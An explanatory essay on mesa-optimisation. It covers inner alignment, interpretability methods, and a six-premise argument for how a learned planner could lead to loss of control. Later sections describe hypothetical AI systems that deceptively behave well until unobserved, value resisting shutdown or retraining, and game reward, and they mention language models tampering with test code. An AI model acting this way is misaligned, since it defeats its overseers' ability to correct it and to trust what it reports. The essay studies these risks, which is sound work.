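# Mesa-optimisation as a route to loss of control, and what interpreting learned planners in games shows about it

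## What is a learned optimiser?

A learned optimiser is a program, produced by machine learning, that itself searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well against some goal. AI safety researchers usually call it a mesa-optimiser. It interests them because developers choose the measure by which they train such a program, but nobody writes down the goal that guides its search, and the two may differ. The idea began as a theoretical argument, and researchers have since looked inside neural networks that play chess, run mazes or solve Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets). They still dispute whether any of these networks is a mesa-optimiser.

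A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a formula that turns the 30,000 numbers in a 100-by-100-pixel colour picture into 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. The developer defines a loss, a quantity that is large when the formula's answers are bad, and tunes the parameters to make it small.

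Developers usually tune a network by gradient descent. For every parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each step changes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the full set of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slopes and η is a small step size. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train game-playing systems, the developer supplies a reward instead (a point for each box on its target, say), and training shifts the parameters towards behaviour that collects more of it. Either way, the score depends on the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same answers throughout training get the same score, even if their internal calculations are very different.

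### Being optimised and being an optimiser

Training optimises a network by searching for good parameter settings, but the trained network may not optimise anything itself. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle very well because a human designer searched through possible designs and picked one that would, but the cap itself runs no search. On their account, most image classifiers also run no search.

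"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies, with parameter settings as its search space and the loss as its objective. A route-planning program also qualifies. If gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimiser in this sense, gradient descent is called the base optimiser and the network the mesa-optimiser, from a Greek prefix used as the opposite of "meta". The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

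Evan Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP in 2021, called optimisation notoriously hard to define and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as one rival approach. On this approach, roughly, a thing has goals if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as though it had goals. Hubinger described his own paper's definition as very mechanistic. It concerns the algorithm inside a network, so an observer can't settle whether the network is a mesa-optimiser by watching its behaviour, however purposeful it looks. Hubinger and colleagues also conceded in 2019 that nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimiser", which would make it hard to judge any given network even if we could inspect its internals.

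### Two objectives and two alignment problems

The base objective is the reward or loss that programmers specify and that training uses to select a network's parameters. The mesa-objective is whatever a mesa-optimiser uses to score the options it searches over. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective, which is a scoring rule that happened to produce good results during training. Once training ends, the network picks options using the mesa-objective, and the base objective no longer has any part in what the network does.

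Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors are red. A second objective, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, would earn exactly the same reward. Now put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It may head for the door. It may also head, quite reliably, for the red objects, and then it is what the paper calls pseudo-aligned: its objective agreed with the base objective on the training data and parts from it elsewhere. (It may also just blunder about, a more ordinary kind of failure.)

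Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, while outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intended. Suppose the programmers wanted the agent to leave the building, but it also gets rewarded for going through cupboard doors. An agent that walks into a cupboard has learned the reward correctly, so this is an outer alignment failure. The agent that chases red objects has an inner alignment failure. A network that doesn't search has no mesa-objective, so it can't have an inner alignment problem in this strict sense, though it can still go wrong in new surroundings.

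The usual analogy is biological evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, and it produced human brains, which plan and pursue goals of their own. Few people care how common their genes become, and some choose not to have children. So one optimiser produced another with a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative comparison and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

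The analogy between human evolution and AI training has drawn a good deal of criticism. Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* objects that people were never trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Each human brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one trained system meeting new inputs. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding, since developers choose the environments and the rewards. It adds that a genome contains no concept of genetic fitness for a brain to aim at, whereas gradient descent has clearly given language models very complex concepts, including that one. Evolution still shows that an optimiser can produce another optimiser with different goals, but these objections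 greatly weaken any attempt to predict from human history how often, or how badly, trained networks will diverge from their base objectives.

### Three programs in a corridor

A hypothetical example shows how little we can learn about a program from its good behaviour in training. The program starts on square 4 of a corridor of seven squares, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, and can step left, right, up or down. In training, the exit is always on square 7.

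One program is a lookup table with an entry for each square, and every entry is "right". Another follows a reactive rule. It steps sideways until it is level with the exit, then steps up or down towards it. The last is a small search program. It generates sequences of moves, uses its map to work out where each would end, gives the top score to the shortest one that ends on the exit, and carries that one out.

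In training, all three reach the exit by stepping right three times. If the exit is moved to square 1, the lookup table still steps right to square 7 and keeps pressing against the end wall, while the reactive rule and the search program step left three times and reach the exit. In a third layout, the exit is at the end of a side passage. The passage opens above square 1 and runs back over the corridor, behind a solid wall, to a point directly above square 6. The reactive rule steps right twice, to the square just beneath the exit, and bumps against the wall indefinitely. The search program reaches the exit in nine moves, going left three squares, up one and right five, even though the first three moves take it away from the exit.

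Only the search program would be an optimiser under the 2019 definition, and it would be a mesa-optimiser only if training had produced it. Its success in the side passage isn't what makes it an optimiser, because a lookup table with an entry for every possible maze would make the same moves. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that learns the right output separately for each input can never be a mesa-optimiser.

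The search program can also fail in its own way, by planning competently for the wrong goal. Suppose a green lamp hangs over square 7, and the program gives its top score to sequences that end under the lamp. Its behaviour in training stays the same. If the exit is then moved to square 1 and the lamp stays on square 7, the program walks right, just as the lookup table does. The two can be told apart by blocking the corridor between squares 5 and 6 and leaving a way round. The lookup table keeps pushing against the block, while the search program takes the detour and reaches the lamp instead of the exit.

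### Plans, planning and search

Plans, planning and search each require different evidence, although everyday speech uses the words almost interchangeably. A plan is a sequence of future actions that a system represents before carrying it out. A program that fetches a stored sequence, "right, right, right", has a plan in this sense even if it never computes what those moves would lead to. Planning means choosing the current action by forming plans and evaluating their predicted consequences. Search means generating several full or partial plans, scoring them and selecting the best. A program that drafts one route, predicts a collision and repairs the draft is planning, but only borderline searching. Finding a plan inside a network therefore doesn't establish that the network is a mesa-optimiser, which must also search over plans and score them using an internal objective.

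In reinforcement learning, a model is a component that predicts what state of the world will follow from an action. Designers of a model-based agent build one in, usually along with a procedure that plans with it. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, which was designed to run a tree search over its own internal representation of future states, and the leading Go, chess and shogi programs of the time, which used hard-coded tree search guided by learned heuristics. Designers of a model-free agent build in neither component, and the agent learns from reward alone which actions tend to earn it. The term describes only what designers build in, so training may still produce a planner. The same paper suggests that a model-free agent with a sufficiently expressive network could learn something like TreeQN's search, though when training would favour that is a separate question. Model-free agents that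 plan are therefore valuable to study, because training must have produced their planners.

### Four tools for looking inside

To find out which algorithm a network runs, researchers read or alter its activations, the numbers each layer computes from an input. They mainly use four methods: probes, ablation, activation patching and steering.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For a network that has learned to solve mazes, researchers might run it on thousands of mazes, record its activations at the start of each, and label each record with the turn the network later took at the first junction. They then train the probe, often just a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, to predict the turn. If it predicts well on mazes that weren't used to train the probe, the activations contain information about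 which turn the network will take.

A probe can read information from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Its middle layer has three units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first and third units recovers i + j and k perfectly, but replacing the 5 and the 4 with any other values leaves the output at 9.

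Real networks also contain information that doesn't affect their output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the parts of the network's representation that correspond to the objects, although altering those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, by contrast, alterations changed the answer even where probes could recover little.

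A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that, in work on language, a probe can score well by memorising individual words, so researchers run control tasks in which they give the words random labels and check whether the probe does nearly as well. In a maze game, a reactive network's future moves follow from the maze's layout, and its activations probably contain a copy of that layout. A powerful enough probe could likewise compute the route from the copy and output a "plan" that the network never formed. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with a probe on the raw maze.

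The remaining tools are causal interventions, in which researchers change something inside the network and observe whether its behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. Ablation removes a component, typically by setting its activations to zero. If the maze network then gets lost, the component mattered, but perhaps not for the reason researchers supposed. Zeroing can produce activations unlike any that occur in normal running, as noted in the documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments. The network may then fail simply because of the disruption. A more careful design removes only the directions in the activations from which a probe reads the property. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues (2021) did this and, as a control, removed the same number of random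 directions.

Activation patching swaps activations between two runs, so the inserted values come from real inputs. Suppose the exit is on the left in one maze (the "clean" run) and on the right in an otherwise identical one (the "corrupted" run). Researchers can copy one component's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the network now turns left, that component was sufficient to restore the behaviour. They can also copy from the corrupted run into the clean one, and if the left turn disappears, the component was necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first test denoising and the second noising. The two can disagree. If two components hold duplicate copies of the exit's position, either one may be enough to restore the turn, though neither is necessary for it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023)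 found that different ways of corrupting the input and measuring the effect could also lead to different interpretations.

Steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations while the network runs. Researchers might take the direction that a probe associates with "left at the first junction", add it in a maze where the network would otherwise go right, and see which way it turns. This tests whether the network uses the feature the probe found. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews one intervention study, on grammatical agreement, which concluded that probes can identify features a model uses, and another which concluded that they do not always do so. Steering can also mislead, because a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any network. A left turn followed by a sensible route from the new position is much better evidence of a plan than a left turn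 into a wall.

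## Why would training produce a planner whose goal differs from the training objective?

Mesa-optimisers are a concern only if training sometimes favours networks that search rather than merely react, and if the objective of that search can differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues argued for both in 2019 on theoretical grounds, but they called the conditions that lead training to a mesa-optimiser "very poorly understood" and expected such systems mainly in machine learning more advanced than that of the time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reported a model-free agent that had learned to plan, so the idea that training can produce a planner no longer rests on theory alone. The theory still matters for predicting when this will happen and what such a planner will aim at.

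### Doing the work in training or at run time

Some tasks don't need search. A network can play noughts and crosses perfectly by learning a few simple rules, so it gains nothing from looking ahead. Chess has far too many positions for such rules to be enough. Hubinger and colleagues thought a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like the tree search that designers built into the chess programs of the time.

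The paper treats this as a question of whether optimisation happens during training or when the network runs. Gradient descent can tune the network until it outputs good moves directly, or it can build a network that works out a good move for each position it meets. To compare the two, the paper measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten halvings, or ten bits.

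Suppose training has P bits to spend, a number roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The task comes in N versions (N different mazes, say), each of which calls for completely different behaviour. Let x be the bits of optimisation that the trained network performs for itself in each maze, and f(x) the bits that training must spend to build a network capable of this. Training spends the remainder, P − f(x), on tuning behaviour directly, and has to spread it over all N mazes. A search procedure can apply its full x to whichever maze it is in. The total optimisation per maze is therefore

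(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total as large as possible.

The paper doesn't specify f. As an example, let P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², so each extra bit of run-time search takes more to build than the one before. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives 1 − 2x/N = 0, or x = N/2.

| Mazes (N) | Best run-time search (x) | Cost of building it (x²) | Tuning per maze | Total per maze | Total with no search |
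|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 400 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 100 mazes the formula gives x = 50, which would take 2,500 bits, more than training has, so it puts all its bits into search. Search improves the total by 2.5% with ten mazes and more than triples it with 100. With N mazes, training has to use N bits of tuning to give each maze one more bit, whereas one more bit of run-time search helps in all the mazes at once. Extending the search is therefore worthwhile as long as building the next bit of it takes fewer than N bits.

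Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and the result depends heavily on f. With f(x) = x², a very small amount of search uses almost no bits. But a real search procedure doesn't help until it can generate options, predict where they lead and compare them. Suppose any search uses at least 500 bits, so that f(x) = 500 + x² whenever x is above zero. With 40 mazes, the best available search now gives a total of 22.5 bits, less than the 25 from tuning alone, so training shouldn't build it. With 100 mazes, search still gives more than tuning alone, 22.4 bits compared with 10. The model therefore gives a reason to think that variety favours search, but it doesn't show how much variety a real network would need.

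The assumption that every maze needs completely different behaviour also biases the result towards search. Real mazes have enough in common that a rule such as "don't go back into a dead end" helps in nearly all of them, and training only has to find it once. The model also assumes that a search procedure is equally hard to build however many mazes there are, and it puts no limit on x, although a network can only do so much computation before it has to answer. The paper acknowledges both simplifications in footnotes.

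### Simplicity, memory and small steps

Training may favour search even when tasks vary little, because search can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. A general procedure for finding paths takes less space to describe than every turn in a long maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if training favours short descriptions strongly enough, a network trained on only one maze might learn to solve all mazes. Training does favour simplicity to some extent. Developers often penalise large weights or make parts of a network share weights, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without such measures. But the solution that gradient descent finds most easily need not be the shortest program, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how strongly realistic training would select for mesa-optimisers.

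The network must also have room for a search procedure. A larger or more flexible network can represent more algorithms, some of which search. But size may also make search less likely, since a network with spare room is under less pressure to compress what it learns. Memory more clearly favours search, because a recurrent network, which carries activations from one time step to the next, can store a half-finished calculation and continue it later. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar advantage, since they can reread their intermediate steps.

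The main pressure against learning a planner is time. If training penalises slow computation, it favours working out good responses beforehand and storing them as heuristics. The 2019 paper offers the speculative conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) formally describes how work can move from run time into training. Roughly, a network internalises a slower process if new parameter settings bring its average loss to within a small margin of that process's loss, while running faster than that process on every input. One example is self-play, as in a 2017 game-playing program whose network learned to propose directly the moves picked by a tree search that used the network. So a search that was useful at one stage of training may later be replaced by a network that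 produces the same answers without it.

That program also had search built in, and the stronger the hand-written search around a network, the less the network gains from learning to search internally. Developers could also keep each system's tasks narrow, and Hubinger and colleagues mention building many specialised services instead of one general system. But tasks that involve predicting people, such as predicting human text, may encourage search, because people plan and a network that can model planning might reuse that ability to plan for itself. Hanada also sees mesa-optimisation as possible whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word.

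Finally, gradient descent has to be able to find a planner. It improves a network through small changes, so it may never reach an excellent search procedure if the partly built versions perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. They list pressures for and against mesa-optimisation but don't say how strong each one is. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites their 2019 paper for the claim that compression, varied environments and tasks that need planning make mesa-optimisation "likely in capable systems". It adds no new evidence on this point, and the 2019 argument doesn't establish that mesa-optimisation is likely.

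### What newer theory adds

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives the most direct recent result, which concerns reachability. It studies depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it goes, then backs up and tries another. The paper proves that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn a two-layer mechanism for this search under gradient flow (gradient descent with vanishingly small steps). It also finds that extra layers make the look-ahead exponentially longer, which supports the argument that capacity matters.

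So small steps can lead to search in at least one case, but the conditions were favourable. The proof holds the first layer fixed and uses a specially symmetric set of training graphs. The network also trains on written-out reasoning steps, and it is easier to explain how a network learns search from worked steps than how it develops search because searching helps it win games. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* notes that large trained models seem to search only approximately, guided by heuristics.

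Evidence on variety comes mostly from a neighbouring subject, in-context learning, where a network picks up a task from the examples in its input. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on three kinds of task. In the simplest, each training sequence consists of coloured balls drawn from one of D urns, each with its own mix of colours, and the network must predict the next ball. It can memorise the D urns and infer which one the balls probably came from, or it can count the colours so far and predict from the counts, which also works for urns that weren't in the training data.

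The trained networks behaved like the memorising strategy when there were few urns and like the counting strategy when there were many. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity. A list of urns gets longer with every urn added, while the counting rule stays much the same. Their explanation is close to the compression argument of 2019, and the result shows variety having the predicted effect in real networks.

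But it also shows that, at intermediate values of D, networks that started with the general method switched to memorising as training continued. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises that this switch never happens when data diversity is high enough, and puts the threshold at about 7,000 in its setting. In the simplified mathematical model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rose during training with 10 training tasks and fell steadily with 100. None of these networks needed to search, since counting balls doesn't involve comparing plans. The results make it more plausible that variety pushes networks towards general methods, but they don't show whether the general method will be a search.

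### Search or a bundle of heuristics?

A network might instead learn many rules of thumb, each applying in certain situations. Hubinger and colleagues thought training favoured this outcome for many 2019 models, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shape a network's internal structure, predicts that learned programs will often behave like "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". If that is right, there may be no single mesa-objective to align.

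The usual reply is that heuristics have to be prepared in advance, while search can deal with the case at hand. In a branching game, almost every position is new, so a collection of heuristics should fail sooner than search. This is a good reason to expect search in chess or Sokoban, but a weaker one in tasks where new cases closely resemble old ones. A system can also easily combine the two, as chess programs do when they use heuristics to decide which lines to search. The algorithm that Bush and colleagues found in their Sokoban agent strongly resembled a search running in parallel from both ends of the problem.

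The objection is stronger against the next step of the argument, which infers that a network has a coherent goal from the fact that it searches. A network could run several small searches, each with its own way of scoring options, and switch between them according to the situation. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough structure for us to expect coherent objectives, though they admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The assumption matters because a goal that operates only in one kind of maze is much less worrying than one the network pursues everywhere.

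### Many goals fit the same training data

Now suppose that training has produced a network that searches for a single objective. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship between the two objectives as a pair of nested choices:

θ* = the θ that maximises the average of O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the π that maximises the average of O_mesa(π | θ)

Here θ is the set of parameters, π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), O_base is the base objective and O_mesa is the mesa-objective. The first line describes training, which picks parameters by how well the resulting policy scores on O_base. The second describes an idealised network that picks the best policy by its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa doesn't appear in the first line, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

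The planner could learn to pursue red doors, as in the earlier example, or anything else that always accompanies the reward. The paper concludes that when the data leave many objectives indistinguishable, most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. This argument moves rather quickly from how many objectives fit the data to which ones training will produce. Wrong objectives may far outnumber right ones, but training doesn't choose among them at random, and it could strongly favour the right one if that is the easiest to learn.

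Developers can also remove particular ambiguities. A few training mazes with blue doors and red furniture would separate doors from redness. But they have to think of each ambiguity first, and a rich environment may contain many.

Training data can show what is rewarded and still not favour an agent that pursues it. In one hypothetical case, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns the lamp on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light and not from the button. Yet an agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. Training scores what the agents do, so both get the same score.

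### Proxies, approximations and useful mistakes

Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways for a mesa-optimiser to be pseudo-aligned. In proxy alignment, it pursues something that was correlated with the base objective during training. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for clean floors might have the mesa-objective of sweeping a dusty floor as many times as possible. This produces clean floors in training, but if the robot later gets the chance to scatter the dust, it will do so in order to sweep again. The paper calls this side-effect alignment, because clean floors are a by-product of pursuing the mesa-objective. Another robot might aim to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors as a means to that end, which is called instrumental alignment, but it also vacuums up the soil from a potted plant.

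Approximate alignment arises when the network can't represent the base objective exactly. For example, a hypothetical delivery agent is rewarded for quick journeys, but its internal map rounds the time for each street to the nearest minute. The streets in training are long, so the rounding errors hardly matter. In an old town, a route of sixty short streets takes 25 minutes, at 25 seconds per street. The agent rounds each street down to zero and scores the whole route as taking no time.

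In suboptimality alignment, a system behaves well because it makes a mistake. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, so it cleans until it learns that the dirt still exists. In a less contrived example, a system first finds a simple strategy that suits the developers, and finds a complicated one that doesn't only after running for long enough. In both cases, better reasoning makes the behaviour worse. Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as the training objective requires in order to pursue a different goal later, is another, more dangerous possibility.

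Training can favour a proxy even when the base objective is also available, partly because a proxy takes less computation to pursue. An agent that cares only about the base objective has to work out at run time what leads to it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to calculate that stubbing it slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need that calculation, which leaves more computation for planning. A penalty on slow computation makes search less likely, as noted earlier, but if search develops anyway, the same penalty favours searching for a proxy.

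Proxies may also be simpler to describe, especially when they refer to something directly visible, such as a colour. Early humans could not perceive DNA, so an innate goal of spreading genes would have needed a built-in model of genetics. Critics of the evolution analogy point out, however, that language models do acquire such abstract concepts. Gradient descent would also tend to produce a network that pursues a proxy first, because this may require fewer parts. Such a network has to model how its actions affect the proxy, while one that pursues the base objective may also have to model how the proxy is connected to that objective. The paper offers this as an informal argument, and it suggests only that a network will go through a stage of pursuing proxies, which further training could still correct.

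Pierucci and colleagues review experiments that give the general worry some support. In these experiments, agents competently pursued goals that nobody had rewarded, though this behaviour doesn't show that the agents were searching.

### Is reward a goal at all?

Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward in reinforcement learning changes the network by strengthening the computations that produce rewarded behaviour, and that this does not automatically make the network care about reward. He therefore objects to treating the base objective as a goal that the network either adopts or misses, as the discussion so far may have suggested.

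Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While it does this, its calculations are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those calculations. Later the robot may learn that the button changes its own network. It still has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any calculation aimed at pressing it. Turner accepts that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. But it selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin. Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms end up with the reward-maximising policy, but he points out that they rely on far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

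Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. An agent can have a mesa-objective that matches the base objective without being a reward optimiser. In the maze example, an agent that heads for doors of any colour is robustly aligned in the 2019 sense, but it would not be a reward optimiser if it preferred a door that earned nothing to a reward with no door. Turner's argument is therefore compatible with much of the older one, and supports its claim that selection by reward doesn't fix an agent's goal. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, commented under Turner's essay that the paper already contained the basic point. Turner disagreed, partly because the paper calls reward an "objective" throughout. The two arguments differ more on what training produces. Turner expects policies, at least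 early and midway through training, to consist of heuristics that different situations activate, and doubts that they will have one crisp inner objective.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a stronger objection in the same discussion. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than a policy of completing the task, so gradient descent should come to favour it. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent might settle on the task early, while pursuing the task and pursuing reward still lead to the same behaviour, and then avoid situations that would change its goal. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if the two lead to different behaviour only in rare and extreme cases, such as an agent taking control of its own reward. He found it less plausible where small differences are constant,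 as with human raters, where an agent can almost always score slightly higher by predicting what the rater will like. Which view is right depends largely on how often training exposes such differences, which will vary between systems.

Both sides can now cite evidence from language models, which sometimes write the expected answers to a test directly into their code instead of solving the problem. In a later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argues that this is an unintended way of doing the task, not an attempt to control the reward signal. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he concedes that nobody can yet reliably test why a model acted as it did, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. He also thinks reward optimisation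 is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, and so may have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen.

Some readers of the post thought the distinction mattered less than Turner believed. One described OpenAI's o3 model as trying to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, which includes tampering with test code. Another pointed out that with a true reward optimiser, inner alignment as traditionally understood would no longer be the problem, and developers would have to concentrate on a reward that the system couldn't game or seize.

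## How could such a planner lead to loss of control?

A planner with the wrong goal isn't necessarily dangerous. A Sokoban program that pushed boxes onto the wrong squares would fail its puzzles, and its developers would retrain it. For people to lose control, the system would need a far more dangerous goal, and their attempts to stop it would have to fail.

### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The new wording also covers cases in which people know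 how to regain control but doing so would be extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on whether regaining control is costly or impossible. It adds that an irreversible loss would last indefinitely but need not mean extinction.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a company couldn't switch off a faulty model for one afternoon, that would arguably count as loss of control under the European definition but not under Bengio's.

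Assessors look at what systems can do and at what they tend to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the relevant capabilities: autonomous planning and action, evading oversight, persuasion, acquiring money and computing power, cyber attacks, and AI research itself. It reports growing evidence of all these capabilities but judges them still insufficient for a loss of control. It also cites tests in which systems used their limited capabilities, for instance to avoid being replaced. The consensus appeared in August 2026, but its judgement on capabilities comes from Bengio's report of February, and systems have improved since then.

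### The argument in six premises

Bengio's definition doesn't mention goals or planning, so a learned planner is only one possible cause of loss of control. A hypothetical system that runs a chain of warehouses shows how it could be one. Its developers reward it for every order that reaches a customer on time. The trained network makes plans, but it scores them by how many parcels leave the loading bay. In training, more parcels leaving the bay always meant more orders delivered. Six things have to be true for this system to cause a loss of control by the route that worries researchers.

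1. The system searches over plans. Search lets it find ways to a result that training never rehearsed, such as a new arrangement with a haulage firm. If it only has learned habits, it may fail badly in new situations, but it's less likely to invent a new strategy for getting round its overseers.

2. It searches for plans that score well on an internal objective. A single objective makes its separate choices add up. If different situations trigger different scoring rules instead, the system may rush parcels out of one warehouse and hoard them in another, and its errors will partly cancel.

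3. The internal objective differs from the base objective. The system might start sending out empty boxes, which count as parcels but satisfy no customer. If the two objectives match, inner alignment has succeeded, and any remaining danger comes from what the developers chose to reward.

4. The objective reaches beyond the task at hand, in time or scope. If next year's parcels count too, it matters to the system's score who runs the warehouses next year. If only today's parcels count, the system gains nothing by securing influence for tomorrow.

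5. The system understands its own training and oversight. It can then predict that staff will retrain it if they find the empty boxes, and plan around their inspections. Without this understanding it sends out the boxes openly, and staff have a good chance of noticing.

6. The system is capable enough that correction fails. Staff try to retrain it, switch it off or work around it, and none of this succeeds at a bearable cost. If the premise is false, the result is an incident, perhaps an expensive one, after which people are back in charge.

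The argument needs all six premises to be true, which leaves plenty of room for doubt. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. The probabilities have to be conditional because one cause can make several premises more likely. For example, training a system on year-long business projects makes search, far-reaching goals and knowledge of its overseers all more likely. Estimating the six probabilities separately and multiplying them could therefore badly understate the risk.

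Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time certainly didn't produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They worried most about systems whose objectives and search procedures would carry over to the real world. A chess network could satisfy the first three premises and still pose no such danger, because its plans consist only of chess moves.

### Why many goals call for the same means

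The idea that a far-reaching goal could lead to a struggle over control rests on an older argument that some things, such as resources and staying switched on, help with almost any goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for this argument.

For example, suppose a system is trying to complete as many units of some task as it can. It has one machine, which completes one unit a day, and it can stop work for a day to acquire a second. Over T days, it completes T units if it works throughout, or 2(T − 1) if it acquires the second machine first. Acquiring the machine is better whenever T is more than 2. Over 30 days, it yields 58 units instead of 30. The result is the same whether the units are parcels sent, pages translated or boxes pushed.

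Now suppose the developers plan to switch the system off at the end of day 10. The total falls from 58 to 18, so a plan that prevents the switch-off scores 40 more. Retraining the system on day 10 to pursue a different goal would lower the total by the same amount, as measured by its current goal. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a mesa-optimiser would probably give a low score to being shut down or never deployed, since both reduce its future influence.

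The same calculation shows when the argument fails. With a one-day horizon, acquiring the machine produces nothing, while working produces one unit. A system that only has to send 20 parcels, and places no value on speed or on further parcels, has little use for a second machine. A goal can also include the limits people want, such as leaving the off switch alone. Acquiring resources may take more than it gives back, or be too risky. The search also has to include such plans. A chess program would play better on a faster computer, but it searches only over moves on the board, so it can't find a plan for getting one.

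### Complying now to act later

If a system has a long-term goal that people will change when they notice it, behaving well can help the system achieve that goal by keeping people from noticing it. A system that behaves well for this reason is deceptively aligned.

*Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular explanation of the idea, imagines a robot whose makers want it to throw strawberries into a metal bucket. The bucket was the brightest thing in training, so the robot learned to throw strawberries at bright things. The makers then test it at night beside a streetlight. If the robot only reacts to what it sees, it throws a strawberry at the streetlight, and they retrain it. If it is a capable planner, it may predict the retraining and keep throwing into the bucket until nobody is watching, then switch to streetlights. The usual remedy, testing in more varied conditions, would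 then fail on systems that understand the test.

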